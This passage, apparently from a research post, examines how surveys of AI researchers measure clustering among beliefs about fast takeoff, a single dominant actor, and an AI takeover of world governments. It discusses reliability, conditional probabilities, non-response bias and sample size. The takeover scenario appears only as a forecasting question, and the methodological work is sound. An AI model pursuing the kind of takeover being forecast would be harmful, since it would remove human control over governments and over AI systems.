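- Among the 289 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed for the first time, those who expected HLMI sooner did not expect individual milestones sooner. The milestones included an AI-written bestseller and a robot that folds laundry. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the test was a weak one, but one would expect these beliefs to go together. If a survey can miss that link, it could also miss one between takeoff speed and the number of actors.
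- In 2023, people whom Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away. People who had to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.
- In the same survey, 196 of the 2,778 respondents (7%) gave probabilities that fell over time for an event having already happened, which is impossible.
- Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people had seen example odds for rare events.

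A wording change that affects everyone equally does not change a correlation. But people with a settled view would not halve their forecast because the answer format changed, so these effects suggest that many respondents form their answer only when asked.

Retests on other subjects give an idea of how much noise to expect:

| What people answered | People | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
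| Personality trait scores, combining 44 items | 200 | Two weeks | 0.88 |
| Six numerical items from the General Social Survey | 200 | Two weeks | 0.79 |
| Willingness to take financial risks, four options | 3,712 | Two years | 0.47 |
| Five economic games | 200 | Two weeks | 0.44 |

The two-week figures are from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and the two-year figure is from *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), which also reports a retest in Berlin on a 0-to-10 scale. In that retest, the correlation was 0.54 and a third of people changed their answers by at least two points.

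Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, estimated the reliability of 293 questions from this long-running survey of American adults. Reliability was above 0.85 for 62 questions, between 0.70 and 0.85 for 71, and below 0.70 for the rest, more than half of the total. Questions about opinions are less reliable than questions about facts. According to *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, an earlier analysis of the same survey found average reliabilities of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for the others.

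A question about who will control the world after superhuman AI is very far from a factual question. AI experts may have steadier views on it than the public has on most things, since some of them have thought about it for years. Even so, 0.5 to 0.7 is a reasonable guess for the reliability of a single question, and it changes how to interpret several earlier results.

The strongest correlations Field published between pairs of statements were 0.33. If each statement had a reliability of 0.67, the true correlation is about 0.33 / 0.67 = 0.49. Kilian and colleagues' 79 sets of ratings could reveal a very strong link between speed and centralisation. But with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.22, and a sample of that size would have only about an even chance of distinguishing 0.22 from zero.

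The correlation of 0.81 between two of Carlsmith's premises, by contrast, looks too high. Two answers with reliabilities of 0.67 should not correlate at more than about 0.67, even if they measure the same belief. The ten reviewers may have given much steadier answers than people do in surveys, since they had read a long report and written about it. Chance could also explain the difference, because the interval around 0.81 is wide.

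The third possibility is shared error. The formula assumes that the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in another, but some people give low probabilities to everything, and others write 50% whenever they don't know. Grace and colleagues kept each respondent on one answer format throughout the survey to avoid confusion, so people given the format that elicits later dates gave later dates for every event. If answer format accounts for a fifth of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated forecasts, they will have a correlation of 0.2. Noise can therefore hide clustering or create it, and a single round of answers can't show which has happened.

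### From clustering to the chance that all three are true

Clustering across people gives little evidence that the claims they believe are connected in reality, since people can pick up several beliefs from the same sources. In American politics, a person's view on taxes helps predict their view on gun control, but this doesn't show that lower taxes make gun control less effective.

Clustering doesn't determine the probability of the whole story either, even for the people in the survey. Take again the clustered group in which half the members give each of three claims 0.8 and the other half give each 0.2. Its average joint probability was 0.26 because everyone treated the claims as independent. If everyone thinks the three will happen together or not at all, it is 0.5. If everyone thinks the three overlap as little as their numbers allow, it is 0.2, because someone who gives each claim 0.8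 must give at least 0.4 to all three happening, while someone who gives each 0.2 can give that zero. The survey answers would be the same in each case.

To find out which case applies, a survey has to ask for conditional probabilities. Three yes-or-no events can combine in eight ways, and because the eight probabilities add up to 1, seven numbers describe everything a person believes about them. Here is one imaginary respondent:

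| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 40% |
| Single actor, if takeoff is fast | 60% |
| Single actor, if it isn't | 10% |
| Strike, if takeoff is fast and there is a single actor | 50% |
| Strike, if takeoff is fast and there are several actors | 10% |
| Strike, if takeoff is not fast and there is a single actor | 30% |
| Strike, if takeoff is not fast and there are several actors | 2% |

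This person gives all three a joint probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12%. Their overall probabilities are 40% for a fast takeoff, 30% for a single actor and about 16% for a strike. Nobody could recover the 12% from a survey that recorded only those three figures. Multiplying the three gives 2%, a sixth of the correct figure, and the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 16%.

Only three of the seven numbers go into the joint probability. The other four show whether the person thinks one event makes another more likely. The answers are still opinions. The claim that a fast takeoff would produce a single winner would need evidence such as how long leading companies and countries have kept their technological leads and how quickly their methods spread.

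### Who gets asked, and who replies

Who a survey reaches can change the average answer a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, attendees' median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers gave a median of 5% for nearly the same question in 2023. Changes in wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but most people wouldn't attend an event on AI risk unless they already found it interesting or worrying.

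Researchers who write to everyone on a list avoid this problem, but not everyone replies. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Grace and colleagues described their survey only vaguely in the invitations so that people's views on AI wouldn't affect whether they took part, and found no sign of a large bias. Zhang and colleagues found that people who replied had somewhat less-cited work and were more likely to be academics than those who didn't.

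Non-response to their retest is more worrying. Of the people who didn't reply the second time, 29% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. Researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, so the retest may have lost some of the people with the earliest forecasts. However, the difference in first degrees was no longer significant after controlling for other characteristics.

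Checks like these compare backgrounds or average opinions. A correlation depends on how often beliefs occur together, so it can be badly wrong even when the averages look fine. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people to a survey about two unrelated beliefs, A and B, each of which 30% accept. In the first case, people who accept at least one belief find the subject interesting and reply 30% of the time, while those who accept neither reply 10%. In the second, people with a consistent outlook, who accept both or neither, reply 30% of the time, while those who accept only one reply 10%.

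| | Invited | Replies, first case | Replies, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 90 | 27 | 27 |
| Accept only A | 210 | 63 | 21 |
| Accept only B | 210 | 63 | 21 |
| Accept neither | 490 | 49 | 147 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **202** | **216** |
| **Correlation** | **0** | **−0.26** | **0.44** |

The response rates are 20% and 22%, which is normal for a survey of AI researchers. The beliefs are unrelated among the people invited, but in one survey, believing A would appear to make people less likely to believe B. In the other, the beliefs would appear to cluster substantially. Recruiting from opposite sides of the debate, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration did, creates much the same appearance of clustering.

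The best remedy is to find out what the people who didn't reply think. A follow-up message could ask a few hundred of them, chosen at random, only the three main questions, and offer to pay them. Payment does help, as Grace and colleagues found in 2023 when they offered $50 to one of two pilot groups. So many more of that group replied that they extended the offer to everybody.

### A survey that could answer the question

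The questions would need a starting point that everyone reads the same way. One option is the first date on which AI systems can do 95% of the tasks in jobs that people do entirely on a computer, at least as well as a typical worker and for no more money. Respondents would first say when they expect this, or whether they think it has already happened. Three main questions could follow, each asking for a probability:

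1. **Speed.** Within two years of the starting date, AI systems will be able to do in a month the scientific research that would take all the world's human scientists ten years.
2. **Single actor.** Five years after the starting date, one AI system, company, government or alliance will control more than 80% of the world's computing power for AI, and no combination of rivals will be able to overrule it.
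3. **Strike.** Within ten years of the starting date, one or more AI systems, or people using them, will seize control of most of the world's governments, and nobody will have reversed this ten years later.

The third question includes the words "one or more" so that a respondent can expect a takeover by many systems without expecting a single winner. The thresholds are arbitrary, and other researchers might choose better ones, but they let a respondent tell whether a given future would count. Saeri and colleagues used similar thresholds, with their highest level of harm starting at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They point out that it is hard to make the harms within a level equivalent, since the same level included a lasting authoritarian takeover, which some people would consider far worse than a million deaths.

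Their study was a *Delphi* exercise, in which experts answer, see other participants' anonymous ratings and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri and colleagues write that this reduces disagreement caused only by misunderstood definitions. But the private answers given before the discussion matter most for measuring clustering, because people who have read the same arguments may end up with the same package of beliefs. Researchers could clear up the definitions in test interviews, then collect private answers, and then let participants discuss the forecasts.

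Every respondent would answer all three questions, then the six conditional ones from the table of seven. Asking for the overall probabilities first also makes it possible to check the answers for consistency. Someone who gives a single actor 30% overall, but 60% after a fast takeoff and 50% after a slow one, has contradicted themselves and could correct one of the answers.

#### Several questions for each belief

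Political scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, when Philip Converse argued that most American voters' opinions on different issues were unstable and barely correlated with each other. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, attributed much of this to measurement error in single questions. They removed much of that error by averaging many questions on the same broad issue, such as the government's role in the economy.

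The gain is easy to calculate if the questions are equally good and their errors are unrelated. If one question has reliability ρ, the average of n questions has reliability

nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Three questions with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of 0.75, and three with 0.6 each reach 0.82. So a survey could ask three questions about a single actor, covering its computing power, military strength and ability to set rules for others. More answer options may also help. Alwin and Krosnick found in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* that attitude questions with more options tended to be more reliable, so asking for a probability from 0 to 100% should work better than offering "likely" or "unlikely".

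Studies of voters also suggest a more informative way to report the results, by dividing the variation in answers to a question into three parts: what a person's other opinions predict, what is stable but specific to that question, and what changes each time the question is asked. Suppose the single-actor question has a reliability of 0.6 and a true correlation of 0.7 with belief in a fast takeoff. Then 29% of the variation in the answers is predicted by belief in a fast takeoff, 31% is a stable opinion about the number of actors unrelated to speed, and 40% is noise. With only one round of answers and a speed question whose reliability is 0.5, belief in a fast takeoff would appear to explain just 15%, and the rest would look like independent thinking.

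Asking several questions per belief can also show whether respondents distinguish the beliefs. If answers about a single actor correlate as strongly with answers about a strike as they do with one another, respondents may be giving their general opinion of "AI takeover" each time.

#### General worry and the retest

The survey would also need questions about AI risk in general, so that analysts could calculate the partial correlation between two beliefs among people who are equally worried. A single question would not be enough, because noise in the answers would leave part of the effect of worry in place. Suppose two perfectly measured beliefs each correlate at 0.6 with worry, and correlate with each other at 0.36 only because of it. If the worry question has a reliability of 0.5, its correlation with each belief falls to 0.42, and the partial correlation is (0.36 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) =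 0.22 instead of zero. Three or four general questions would reduce the problem, and at least one should be about a danger other than AI, such as nuclear war, to pick up general pessimism.

The retest should come a few weeks after the first round. By then people would have forgotten most of their exact answers, but their real views would usually not have changed. A gap of two or three years is too long in a field that changes this fast, because real changes of mind would show up as noise.

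Even with a short gap, answering a survey can change people's later answers. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence of this for at least some questions. Someone who has never thought about whether a takeover could be reversed may read about it after the first round. Researchers could detect this effect by asking a few hundred people who had not taken part in the first round the same questions at the time of the retest.

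#### How many people

To estimate a correlation r to within a margin w, with 95% confidence, a survey needs roughly

n = [1.96 × (1 − r²) / w]²

respondents. For a correlation near 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 that is 216, or about 220 with a few to spare. The more exact method for small samples gives an interval from 0.39 to 0.59 with 220 people.

That is enough for the observed correlation. The true one takes more, because correcting for noise means dividing by √(reliability of A × reliability of B), and this widens the margin along with the estimate. Here are the numbers needed to estimate a true correlation of 0.7 to within 0.1, if the reliabilities of single questions are 0.5 and 0.6 and the researchers know them exactly:

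| | Observed correlation | Margin needed on it | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per belief | 0.38 | 0.055 | About 930 |
| Three questions per belief | 0.55 | 0.078 | About 310 |

Tripling the number of questions cuts the number of people needed by two thirds. The researchers would also have to estimate the reliabilities, and retesting 200 people would let them estimate a reliability of 0.6 to within about 0.09. Adding a few hundred respondents to the number in the table would make up for that uncertainty.

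A survey could easily recruit this many people. About 8% of the invitations in the December 2024 AI Impacts round led to usable responses, and at that rate 310 respondents would take about 3,900 invitations. The main burden would be on each person's time, since the survey would have around 20 questions on one subject. AI Impacts gives each respondent a random subset of questions, which works well for averages over many topics, but measuring clustering calls for fewer people who each answer every question.
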